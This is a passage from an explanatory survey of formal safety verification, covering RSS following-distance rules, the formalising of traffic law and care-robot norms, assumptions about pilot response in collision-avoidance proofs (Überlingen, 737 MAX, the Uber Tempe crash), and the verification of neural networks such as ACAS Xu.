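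The same number also determines who is to blame. Under RSS, a leader that brakes harder than B has not responded properly, so if the limit were 8 m/s², the driver of the Porsche would be responsible for that crash even after braking for a child. If the limit were 13 m/s², the follower would be responsible because it was driving too close. A driverless-car manufacturer that chose a low limit could let its cars follow more closely and would be responsible for fewer of the resulting crashes.

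Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves want regulators to set the values. That seems right, because the people in the front car share the risk and did not agree to it. Engineers can calculate how each value would affect the gap and the traffic, but they cannot calculate what drivers may reasonably expect of each other. Courts decide that when they apply the duty of care, and RSS can express the answer as a formula.

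An industry standard, IEEE 2846-2022, is so far a partial step towards a formula for a driver's duty of care. According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in a set of scenarios. It does not cover errors in perception and prediction, or guarantee that the whole system is safe. A companion document listed by IEEE (2024), IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find and check values for these assumptions, but it is a recommended practice, so developers still have a lot of freedom in choosing the values. The companies involved also had a large part in the standard itself. Weast chaired the working group for more than two years, and a status report by IEEE (2022) lists an acting chair from Waymo and a secretary from Uber.

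### Collisions midway through braking

Two years after Mobileye published RSS, Koopman, Osyk and Weast found that its formula could give too short a gap between cars (*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, 2019). They were working on a joint project, funded by Intel, to check and improve RSS. The formula compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. If the follower has better brakes than the leader, the formula can show it stopping safely behind the leader even though the cars would have collided before then.

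Take a follower at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² and a leader at 15 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s². The response time is 0.5 s, and the follower does not accelerate. The follower needs 15 + 56.25 = 71.25 m to stop and the leader needs 37.5 m, so the formula gives a gap of 33.75 m. What happens in between is different:

1. During the response time the leader slows to 13.5 m/s while the follower continues at 30 m/s. The gap shrinks by 7.875 m.
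2. Once both cars are braking, the follower is 16.5 m/s faster, and this difference falls by 5 m/s every second. The speeds become equal after 3.3 s, when both cars are travelling at 3.6 m/s.
3. In those 3.3 s the gap shrinks by another 16.5²/(2 × 5) = 27.225 m.

The follower therefore needs 35.1 m. With a gap of 33.75 m, it hits the leader while still travelling about 3.7 m/s faster. The corrected rule from Koopman and colleagues calculates the closest approach in such cases and uses the larger of the two distances.

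The original proof was valid, but it assumed that the follower's braking b is less than the leader's braking B. Hasuo calls this assumption "crucial". A cautious developer, who assumes that the car ahead has excellent brakes, will never violate it. A developer who tries to make a car more permissive by adjusting B to the vehicle ahead, such as a heavy lorry that brakes poorly, may violate it.

Koopman and colleagues also examined how physical conditions affect the braking values:

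- **Friction.** With some tyres the friction coefficient is above 1, so a rigorous proof cannot put a limit on the leader's braking without also restricting which tyres people may fit. The two cars may also have different grip on the same road, for example if the leader's tyres are on a cleared track and the follower's are on ice beside it.
- **Slope.** On a downhill road, gravity works against the brakes. A 10% slope takes about 1 m/s² from both cars, which increases the 22 m gap in the first example to nearly 26 m.
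- **Bends.** A turning car uses some of its grip to turn. At 20 m/s on a bend with a radius of 100 m, turning takes 4 m/s². If the tyres can provide 6 m/s² in total, about 4.5 m/s² is left for braking.
- **Sensor error.** If the follower in the first example overestimates the leader's speed by 1 m/s, the gap it calculates is about 2.6 m too short. Averaging many measurements reduces such errors, but a car has to react within a fraction of a second, and a run of bad readings is always possible.

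Assuming the worst value for every variable would make the car useless. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps ranging from 1.4 m (a follower with excellent brakes behind a leader with poor ones) to 727 m (a follower on ice behind a leader with excellent grip). They proposed dividing the operational design domain into many small domains, such as flat dry road or icy hills, and proving a safe gap for each. The car would then have to recognise which small domain it is in, a probabilistic judgement that could use clues such as a ball rolling into the street, which suggests a child may follow. The proofs would remain exact, but their usefulness would depend on the car recognising conditions such as ice before it has to brake.

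Other researchers later checked the formula by machine. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X, a successor to the theorem prover behind the ground-robot proofs. They proved that the RSS distance prevents collisions between cars driving in the same direction and between cars driving towards each other in one lane. They also proved that it is the shortest distance that does so, because with any smaller gap some permitted behaviour ends in a crash.

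The main invariant for cars driving in the same direction shows why b must be less than B. While the follower brakes, its position plus v²/(2b) never exceeds the leader's position plus u²/(2B). If the cars touched, their positions would be equal, so v²/b could be at most u²/B. With b less than B, the follower could not then be moving faster than the leader, so it could not be running into the leader. If b is greater than B, this reasoning fails.

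Strauss and Mitsch made b < B an explicit condition, so their theorem does not cover the case that Koopman and colleagues found. They left sideways movement to future work and did not model tyre friction. They also translated a version of the controller into Python, with a proof that the translation preserves safety, assuming the computer's arithmetic has no rounding errors.

Proving that a complete driving system obeys RSS is much harder, because the software that plans a route through traffic is large and often includes machine learning. Hasuo recommends adding a simple supervisor that lets the complex planner drive while the gap is safe and makes the proper response when the gap is about to become unsafe. Engineers then have to verify only the supervisor, but it protects the car only in the kinds of situation for which someone has written and proved a rule. Strauss and Mitsch used their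 formal model to generate a runtime monitor, which watches a system as it operates. In a simulation with a faulty controller that kept accelerating for too long, the monitor raised an alarm early enough that braking could have prevented the crash.

### A benchmark for regulators, or a way to shift blame?

Weast's presentation offered RSS to regulators as an objective performance benchmark that does not depend on any company's technology. A regulator could check whether a car keeps the required distances and makes the proper responses without having to understand its software. According to Mobileye, the China ITS Industry Alliance has approved a standard that uses RSS to define safe distances, dangerous situations and proper responses.

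The way the companies promoted RSS made some people suspicious. Intel announced in October 2017 that the formula would ensure that a self-driving car "does not cause accidents for which it can be blamed", and called for standards that would definitively assign fault. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and a co-inventor of RSS, pointed out in Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) that manufacturers and their suppliers are liable after a crash involving a driverless car. Critics charged that RSS was designed to protect those companies.

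Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, called this a misunderstanding. Under RSS, a car with a green light may not drive into a vehicle that is blocking the junction. It must also avoid a crash that would be someone else's fault, even by crossing a solid line, if it can do so without causing another crash. But it may not choose a minor crash to avoid a serious one, because it could misjudge which is worse, for example by overlooking a baby in the back of a car. Shashua challenged critics to find an accident where RSS and common sense disagree about blame. He said Mobileye had found none among 37 crash types that cover 99.4% of the 6 million crashes in a US government study.

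This reply deals with the most serious version of the charge, since the fifth rule requires much more of a car than avoiding blame. The test of the 37 crash types is less convincing, because Mobileye ran it on its own model and a crash type leaves out details that people often disagree about, such as whether the pedestrian at the red light was a child. The conflict of interest also remains, because manufacturers would benefit from a rule under which a compliant car is never responsible, and they and their suppliers have done much of the work of writing it. Regulators therefore have reason to examine the definitions and parameter values independently before they use RSS as a benchmark.

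### Turning traffic law into logic

Besides the duty of care, a driverless car has to obey traffic law, which contains many rules that are more specific. Some are already close to RSS. German road traffic regulations, for example, require a driver to keep a distance that is generally large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a separate program to check a language model's proposed driving decisions against a formal version of this rule, because putting the rule in the model's instructions would leave the model to interpret it. Like RSS, the formal version assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake harder than the car behind. The word "generally" is hard to formalize because it allows for exceptions that the law does not list but a program must.

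Translating such rules by hand takes experts a long time, so researchers are trying to automate it. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, used 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. One of them forbids a driver on a road with such a line to use the oncoming lane when overtaking. They had a language model translate the rules into Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and if-then rules. In words, the result for this rule is:

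*Driver X must not overtake vehicle Y if X and Y are in the same lane, the next lane carries oncoming traffic, a solid white line separates the two lanes, and X would use the oncoming lane to overtake.*

The original rule omits that the two vehicles are in the same lane and that the line separates opposing traffic. Human readers fill in these facts without noticing, so Zin and colleagues instructed the model to describe the whole scene before writing any code.

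The exceptions make the task harder. Other rules in the set allow a driver to overtake without touching the line, to cross a line that only marks the edge of the road, and to let properly stowed cargo stick out over the line if this protects traffic on the right without endangering oncoming traffic. Another allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases". Under RSS, escaping a collision would count as such a case, but a program can't apply this exception unless someone writes it down and gives it priority over the ban.

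GPT-4.1 translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly with the four-stage instructions, and 12 when it received 19 worked examples instead. It is now well behind the best models, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models could do. The kinds of error are more informative. In one translation based on the examples, the model wrote "and" where the rule about lane markings needed "or". None of the methods captured the connection in the rule that a driver must not begin to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. A theorem prover would not catch these errors because they are in the specification.

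Better models will probably make fewer errors of this kind, but vague terms are a different problem. When a rule required a safe distance, the model often created a condition named "safe distance" without specifying a distance in metres. Someone still had to choose the number, as with RSS, even though the code looked precise. Britain's requirement that driverless cars be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers would leave a translator with even more to decide. Zin and colleagues also found that Prolog was poorly suited to rules about time, such as waiting until a light turns green, and that the model did not consistently record which rule takes priority when two conflict.

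Drivers also break traffic rules in ways that most people accept, such as crossing a line to get around an obstacle. Weast asked in his presentation whether people would forgive a driverless car for doing the same, and translating the law into a formula cannot settle that question.

### A care robot and its exceptions

Some researchers want to formalise social expectations as well as laws. They write social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules, which specify how a system should respond to particular events. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with the example of a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home.

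Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users first agree on principles, such as respect for the person's autonomy. They then choose something that the robot can detect to represent each principle. For autonomy, they chose whether the person agrees to a call for help. Two of the resulting rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not agree. In that case, do not call for 4 minutes.

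Both rules look sensible, but automated checks found two problems. Suppose the person falls at 12:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. The robot must call by 12:03 because of the smoke, but must not call before 12:04 because of the refusal. One tool found this conflict by comparing the rules in pairs. Another tool, which examines all the rules together, found that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, who cannot agree to anything.

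Calinescu and colleagues repaired the rule about falls. The robot now holds back from calling only if the person is responsive and does not agree to the call, and it holds back for 1 minute instead of 4. This means it must also ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether the person reacts, using a learned component that could be wrong.

The repair also changes what the rule means. After the first minute, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call, so the robot may call for help even if the person still refuses. If the smoke alarm sounds just after the fall, the written rules still prevent the robot from calling for most of a minute. Calinescu and colleagues describe an implementation in which the smoke alarm takes priority, but the repaired rule doesn't include that priority. The tools can show that a set of rules is consistent, but people have to decide whether a minute is long enough to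 respect someone's refusal.

Another tool checks whether a design follows the rules. In one design, engineers had accidentally made the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The tool produced a counterexample in which the person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot called for help after five minutes instead of four.

Other recent work aims for more flexibility. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies SLEEC rules while a system is running, so that current circumstances determine which exceptions apply. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, express the rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. A robot could then treat a mumbled answer as weak agreement and weigh it against the danger, instead of having to decide between yes and no. Someone would still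 have to choose how much each consideration counts, and people from different families or cultures may choose differently. Calinescu and colleagues expect some of these disagreements to have no solution, and they consider cancelling the robot a good outcome in such cases.

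## What happens when a proof relies on how people will behave?

The care robot's engineers could revise its rules until they were consistent, but they had no control over how the person on the floor would behave. Many safety arguments depend on what a person will do next. Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-studied example. The equipment usually only gives advice, which a pilot has to carry out within seconds.

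### Five seconds to respond

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed after a series of mid-air collisions. It picks up signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates when each will be closest. At cruising height, it warns the crew about 48 seconds before that moment. If the danger remains at 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew is advised to climb and the other to descend. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, the pilot should switch off the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds.

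ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, and the International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the airliner version already flies on commercial aircraft. ACAS X chooses its advice using a huge table of scores, which its designers calculated from a model that estimates how likely each aircraft is to climb, descend or turn. The scores include a large penalty for a near miss, defined as coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, and a small penalty for each advisory, because pilots would not accept a system that interrupted them too often.

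Nobody can prove that ACAS X prevents every near miss, since two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved something conditional. For each advisory they worked out a "safe region", a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near miss. The theorem has the same form, F → [α]G, as the ground-robot proofs, and it assumes that:

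- the pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds, or 3 seconds if the advisory strengthens an earlier one;
- the pilot then accelerates up or down at a quarter of gravity (g/4) or more, or g/3 for a strengthened advisory;
- the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reused part of this proof and again pointed out its dependence on assumptions such as the pilot's reaction time.

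The amount of warning a crew needs depends on how quickly the pilot responds. In a simple case, two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, and one crew is advised to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s, and must gain 100 ft before the aircraft meet. Accelerating upward at g/4, the aircraft reaches that climb rate in 3.1 seconds and gains 39 ft. The remaining 61 ft take another 2.4 seconds. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, the crew needs 10.6 seconds of warning.

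This calculation assumes that the aircraft stays level during the delay. The proof also allows for a pilot who first moves the wrong way. If the pilot accelerates downwards at g/3 throughout a 3-second delay, the manoeuvre takes 17 seconds, compared with 8.6 seconds if the pilot stays level.

### What the check of ACAS X found

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) compared the safe regions with the advice at nearly 649 billion points in the table. With a 3-second delay, it found counterexamples at 2.3% of the points, about 15 billion, where the table's advice was not provably safe but some other advice was. The remaining 97.7% were not all safe, because they included points where no advice was provably safe.

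In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min towards another that is 1,200 ft higher and descending at the same rate. If neither crew did anything, the first aircraft would pass about 1,000 ft above the second. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off and passes within 67 ft of the other aircraft's height. The researchers traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the designers began improving them. The ACAS X team had also found a similar fault by simulation.

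Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were harmless, because ACAS X can correct its advice a moment later and the first model did not include this. Jeannin and colleagues then proved a theorem that allows for a second advisory, and the number of counterexamples fell to hundreds of millions. The table below gives results for pilots who may accelerate at up to g/3 in either direction before they comply.

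| Pilot starts to follow first advisory | Pilot starts to follow second advisory | Counterexamples | No provably safe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| at once | after 1 s | 353 million | 11.0 billion |
| after 1 s | after 2 s | 139 million | 11.5 billion |
| after 3 s | after 5 s | 278 million | 12.3 billion |
| after 5 s | after 7 s | 545 million | 13.1 billion |

The first two rows look odd because a slower pilot produces fewer counterexamples. Jeannin and colleagues think this happens because a delay makes many situations impossible to resolve, which moves them from the third column to the fourth. A developer who reported only the counterexamples could make the system look better by assuming a slightly slower pilot.

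The comparison also assumed perfect sensors and left out the situations between the table's grid points. More importantly here, the model excludes an intruder with its own collision avoidance system. It therefore does not cover two crews who each respond to an advisory, as they are supposed to when both aircraft have the equipment.

### Überlingen: two safe plans and a collision

On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were flying at 36,000 ft on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, and also a late arrival at another airport, while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alarm and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to ring him. BFU reconstructed the last 50 seconds (times in UTC):

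- **21:34:42.** TCAS warns both crews of traffic.
- **21:34:49.** The controller instructs the Tupolev crew to descend, and they begin to do so.
- **21:34:56.** TCAS advises the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew complies about two seconds later.
- **21:34:59.** The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down.
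- **21:35:03.** The controller repeats the instruction to descend.
- **21:35:19.** The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent. The controller is dealing with the other arrival and does not hear.
- **21:35:32.** The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft. All 71 people on board die.

The BFU concluded that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. It also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS could reverse its advice when a crew did the opposite, but the two aircraft were descending together and never met the conditions for a reversal.

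The Tupolev crew's choice is easier to understand given their rules and training. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. International rules left room for the pilot's judgement. The crew had attended a TCAS course but had never practised in a simulator. The BFU named the contradictory rules as a cause of the accident, along with the staffing in Zurich. The assumption that the pilot follows the advisory therefore depended on manuals, training and the night staffing of a control centre, as well as on the pilot.

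The guidance is clearer now, but pilots still often fail to follow it. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* describes a study in which Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, used radar data from nine million flight hours. According to FlightGlobal, the study covered 1,184 advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. At the 8-second mark, pilots were correctly following 38% of them, ignoring nearly 24% and flying opposite to 33%. Compliance improved markedly after 12 seconds, but for "climb" and "descend" advisories it never exceeded 30%.

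These figures don't show that most conflicts nearly ended in a collision. Almost two thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off, which TCAS often issues when an aircraft is climbing fast towards an altitude where its crew already plans to level off. Eurocontrol could not establish statistically how much the wrong responses reduced safety. But the ACAS X proof assumes that the pilot begins to comply within 5 seconds, and most pilots in this sample, who were using TCAS, were not complying correctly after 8 seconds. If crews respond to ACAS X in the same way, the theorem will often not apply, although it will still be true.

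### The three-second pilot of the 737 MAX

The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on an assumption about pilots in much the same way, although the aircraft had no formal guarantee of this kind. Larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high, so Boeing added software called MCAS. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

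Aircraft makers classify each possible failure by its consequences. A "catastrophic" failure must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. For a "major" failure, the limit is about once in 100,000 hours. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, the crew would recognise the problem and counteract it within about 3 seconds, by trimming the nose back up or switching off the motor that moves the tail, so it classified the failure as major in normal flight. The assumption about pilots therefore helped make it acceptable for MCAS to depend on one sensor.

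In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 the same sequence began on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. That crew did switch off the motor, but at high speed they could not turn the hand wheel that adjusts the tail, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

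The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had tested its assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. A failed sensor also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and sets off alerts about speed and height. The crews in the accidents had to deal with all of this at once, and they did not react as Boeing had assumed.

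Indonesia's investigators concluded that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but still wrong. This makes the case more worrying, because other manufacturers used the same guidelines. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so its staff could not properly assess the system as it changed. In 2020, a US House committee added that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic, a result Boeing had not shared with the FAA.

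The inquiries disagreed about how much blame the crews deserved. The NTSB objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the pilots' actions. Even if the NTSB was right, mistakes by ordinary crews count against the assessment, because it had assumed that such crews would cope.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

The pilots in these accidents were at least flying their aircraft, whereas a person who supervises an automated system may have nothing to do for hours and then have a second or two to prevent a crash. A safety argument that relies on this person includes the further assumption that they will notice the system's mistakes and correct them in time.

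When Uber tested self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, it relied on human operators to intervene in emergencies. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. When it recognised the emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay to prevent needless emergency stops, expecting the operator to intervene, but the operator had been looking at a phone.

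The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

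One distracted operator is weak evidence about people in general, but Stewart (2026) provides experimental evidence in *Acceptance of Self-Driving Vehicles in the United States*. Stewart showed participants videos of a system that recognises traffic signs, with errors he had inserted. He varied his description of the system's capability and the distribution of the errors to see whether either affected people's vigilance. On average, participants detected only 15% of the errors, and neither variation made a difference.

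The 15% comes from people watching a video. They were in no danger, and a misread sign is easier to miss than a pedestrian ahead, so the figure is not an estimate of how often a safety driver would fail. But it is so low that a developer who wants to rely on supervision should have to measure how well people supervise the actual task.

A wrong assumption about human supervision can greatly weaken a safety claim. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours, and its developer assumes that the supervisor catches 99% of such errors. The developer would expect an average of one uncaught error every 100,000 hours. If the supervisor catches only 15%, the average is one every 1,200 hours or so. Even if several supervisors watched independently, it would take 29 people with a 15% detection rate to catch 99% of the errors.

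### Relying less on the assumption

Engineers can replace the ideal pilot with a range of pilots, each with a probability. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou, in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014), applied probabilistic model checking to ACAS X. This method calculates how likely a model is to reach a bad state, while ordinary model checking only establishes whether it can. It suits human behaviour better than a fixed limit of 5 seconds, but its accuracy depends on the probabilities chosen. If a model assumed that 5% of pilots fail to comply and the real figure were the 62% that Eurocontrol found after 8 seconds, it would underestimate the risk from non-compliance about twelvefold. Failures also tend to occur together. At Überlingen the controller intervened because of the same conflict that triggered TCAS, so a model that treated his instruction and the advisory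 as independent would have greatly underestimated the probability of such a clash.

Another approach is to assume the worst. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) dropped the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. They modelled the encounter as a game between two pilots, in which the other pilot may do anything within stated limits, even the most harmful thing out of confusion. They proved that, under certain conditions, the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near miss.

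This covers much more of what happened at Überlingen, but it still needs a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because nobody can be sure of escaping a more agile aircraft. The theorem also shows only that a safe manoeuvre exists, and the pilot still has to fly it. As on the road, caution makes the system less permissive. A system that allows for every possible mistake has to warn earlier and more often, which may teach crews to ignore it.

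Companies can also check whether the assumption still holds. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends that airlines regularly use recorded flight data to follow up TCAS advisories. An airline that finds slow responses can retrain its crews. Pritchett and Fleming report in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (2013) that a training programme improved compliance in an experiment. These checks come too late to help on a flight where the pilot turns the wrong way. A car can track its driver's eyes and react at once, but it then needs a safe way to respond when the driver is not looking. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues warn in *Assured Autonomy* (2020) that coordination between a system and its operator can itself introduce dangerous failures.

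The remaining option is to design the system so that it does not depend on the person. 50 Sky Shades reports that Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the avoidance manoeuvre automatically, partly out of concern that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly. The proof then no longer has to account for the pilot's delay, but automation has its own weaknesses. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, automatic responses made full compliance more common overall but greatly reduced it for climbs that cross the other aircraft's altitude. MCAS was also automatic, and pilots had to react quickly because it acted on a false reading.

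Automation can also protect people from a supervisor's lapse. The car in Tempe was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations. Boeing changed MCAS before the 737 MAX returned to service. The software now compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once per event, and by no more than the pilot can counter with the control column. Crews still have to handle a failed sensor, but MCAS no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly if they respond slowly.

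## What can be proved about components learned from data?

When a safety argument cannot rely on a pilot or driver, software has to recognise the surroundings. In driverless cars, neural networks do most of this recognition. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by collecting examples, labelling them with the right answers, and running a program that adjusts the parameters until the network's answers match the labels.

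The proofs about braking robots and following distances used specifications about gaps and speeds. A camera delivers only brightness values, often millions per image, and nobody can write a formula for which combinations of them show a pedestrian. The formula would have to cover a child behind a parked car, a person in a wheelchair and someone carrying a mattress. If engineers had such a formula, they could program it directly instead of training a network. Labelled examples are a partial substitute, since they specify the right answer only for the images in the collection.

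Fulton and colleagues agree that it is hard to define correctness for a vision system in general, but they think engineers can state some properties that a correct system must have. Many of these involve time. For example, the system must not treat a pedestrian who walks behind a van as having ceased to exist. The Uber car in Tempe violated a property of this kind when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. Existing tools are poorly suited to such properties. Tools for vehicles handle time well, but typically with only 10 to 15 equations about positions and speeds, while tools for vision networks can handle far more inputs, but only one image at a time.

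### Robustness around a single image

Most proofs about vision networks therefore concern local robustness, a narrower property that can be stated without defining a pedestrian. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if it assigns every input within distance ε of x the same class as x. Researchers became interested in this property after finding that changes too small for people to see can make a network misclassify an image.

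For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 1/255, each pixel may independently become up to one step brighter or darker on the usual 256-level scale. A network gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. To prove local robustness, a verifier must show that the original class keeps the highest score for every permitted image.

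Local robustness leaves out a great deal:

- The original answer may be wrong. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post can be perfectly robust about it.
- The proof applies only near images that someone has checked, and a car on the road will meet others.
- Images that look alike to people can be far apart numerically. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel hardly alters its appearance, but pixels at the edges of objects may change by much more than ε. Rain and dusk also change images by more than that.

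Networks trained to be more robust tend to make more mistakes on ordinary images. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2/255, classified 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier proved that 66% were classified both correctly and robustly. For changes of 8/255, the figures for a network of the same type were 57% and 35%.

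### How a verifier works

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a function to the sum. The most common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Take a single unit that computes y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies in [1, 1.2] and x₂ in [0.5, 0.7].

1. The smallest possible difference is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the largest is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7.
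2. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and y lies in [0.3, 0.7].

This proves that y stays below 0.8 for infinitely many inputs at once. A verifier can repeat the calculation layer by layer to bound the final scores.

The bounds always contain the true values, but they may be much too wide. Suppose a network has two identical units and subtracts one from the other, so that y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is 0 for every x. If x lies in [0, 1], each ReLU lies in [0, 1], and the interval calculation gives a minimum of 0 − 1 = −1 and a maximum of 1 − 0 = 1. It ignores that both terms come from the same x. The property "y is at most 0.1" is true, but the bounds [−1, 1] do not prove it.

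One remedy is to divide the input range. With ten pieces of width 0.1, the bounds for each piece are [−0.1, 0.1], which is just tight enough to prove the property. This works for a handful of inputs but not for an image with thousands of pixels.

Another remedy is to calculate with formulas instead of plain intervals. For x in [0, 1], ReLU(x) is x, so y = x − x = 0. The interval [−1, 1] includes the kink in ReLU at zero. A verifier can enclose the kinked curve between two straight lines, which gives bounds of [−0.5, 0.5] for y. It can also treat x ≥ 0 and x < 0 as separate cases, which gives exactly 0 in both.

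An incomplete method calculates bounds on the network's outputs and stops. If the bounds are tight enough, they prove the property; otherwise the answer is "unknown". Given enough time, a complete method always finds a proof or a counterexample by splitting the problem into smaller cases. The time can be enormous, because a network with 300 ReLU units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. The best current tools calculate bounds first and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

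### From 300 units to 138 million parameters

The field's best-known test problem is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table of scores took up more than 2 GB, which might be too much for certified aircraft computers, so researchers replaced it with 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 MB in total. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. With inputs like these, people can write down what the network should do, which they cannot do when the input is a camera image.

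Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten such properties with a complete method that splits a ReLU into cases only when simpler steps have failed. These are some of the results:

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
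| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
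| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

One of the other proofs took 50 hours for a single network. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be harmless because the property was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, and the researchers accepted this behaviour.

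Even proving all of these properties would not have shown that the aircraft never collide, because each property covers a single piece of advice and a collision also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards.

Nine years later, at the July 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property, each within the 116-second limit. The table shows how the winner, α,β-CROWN, did on ACAS Xu and on four sets of image problems.

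| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
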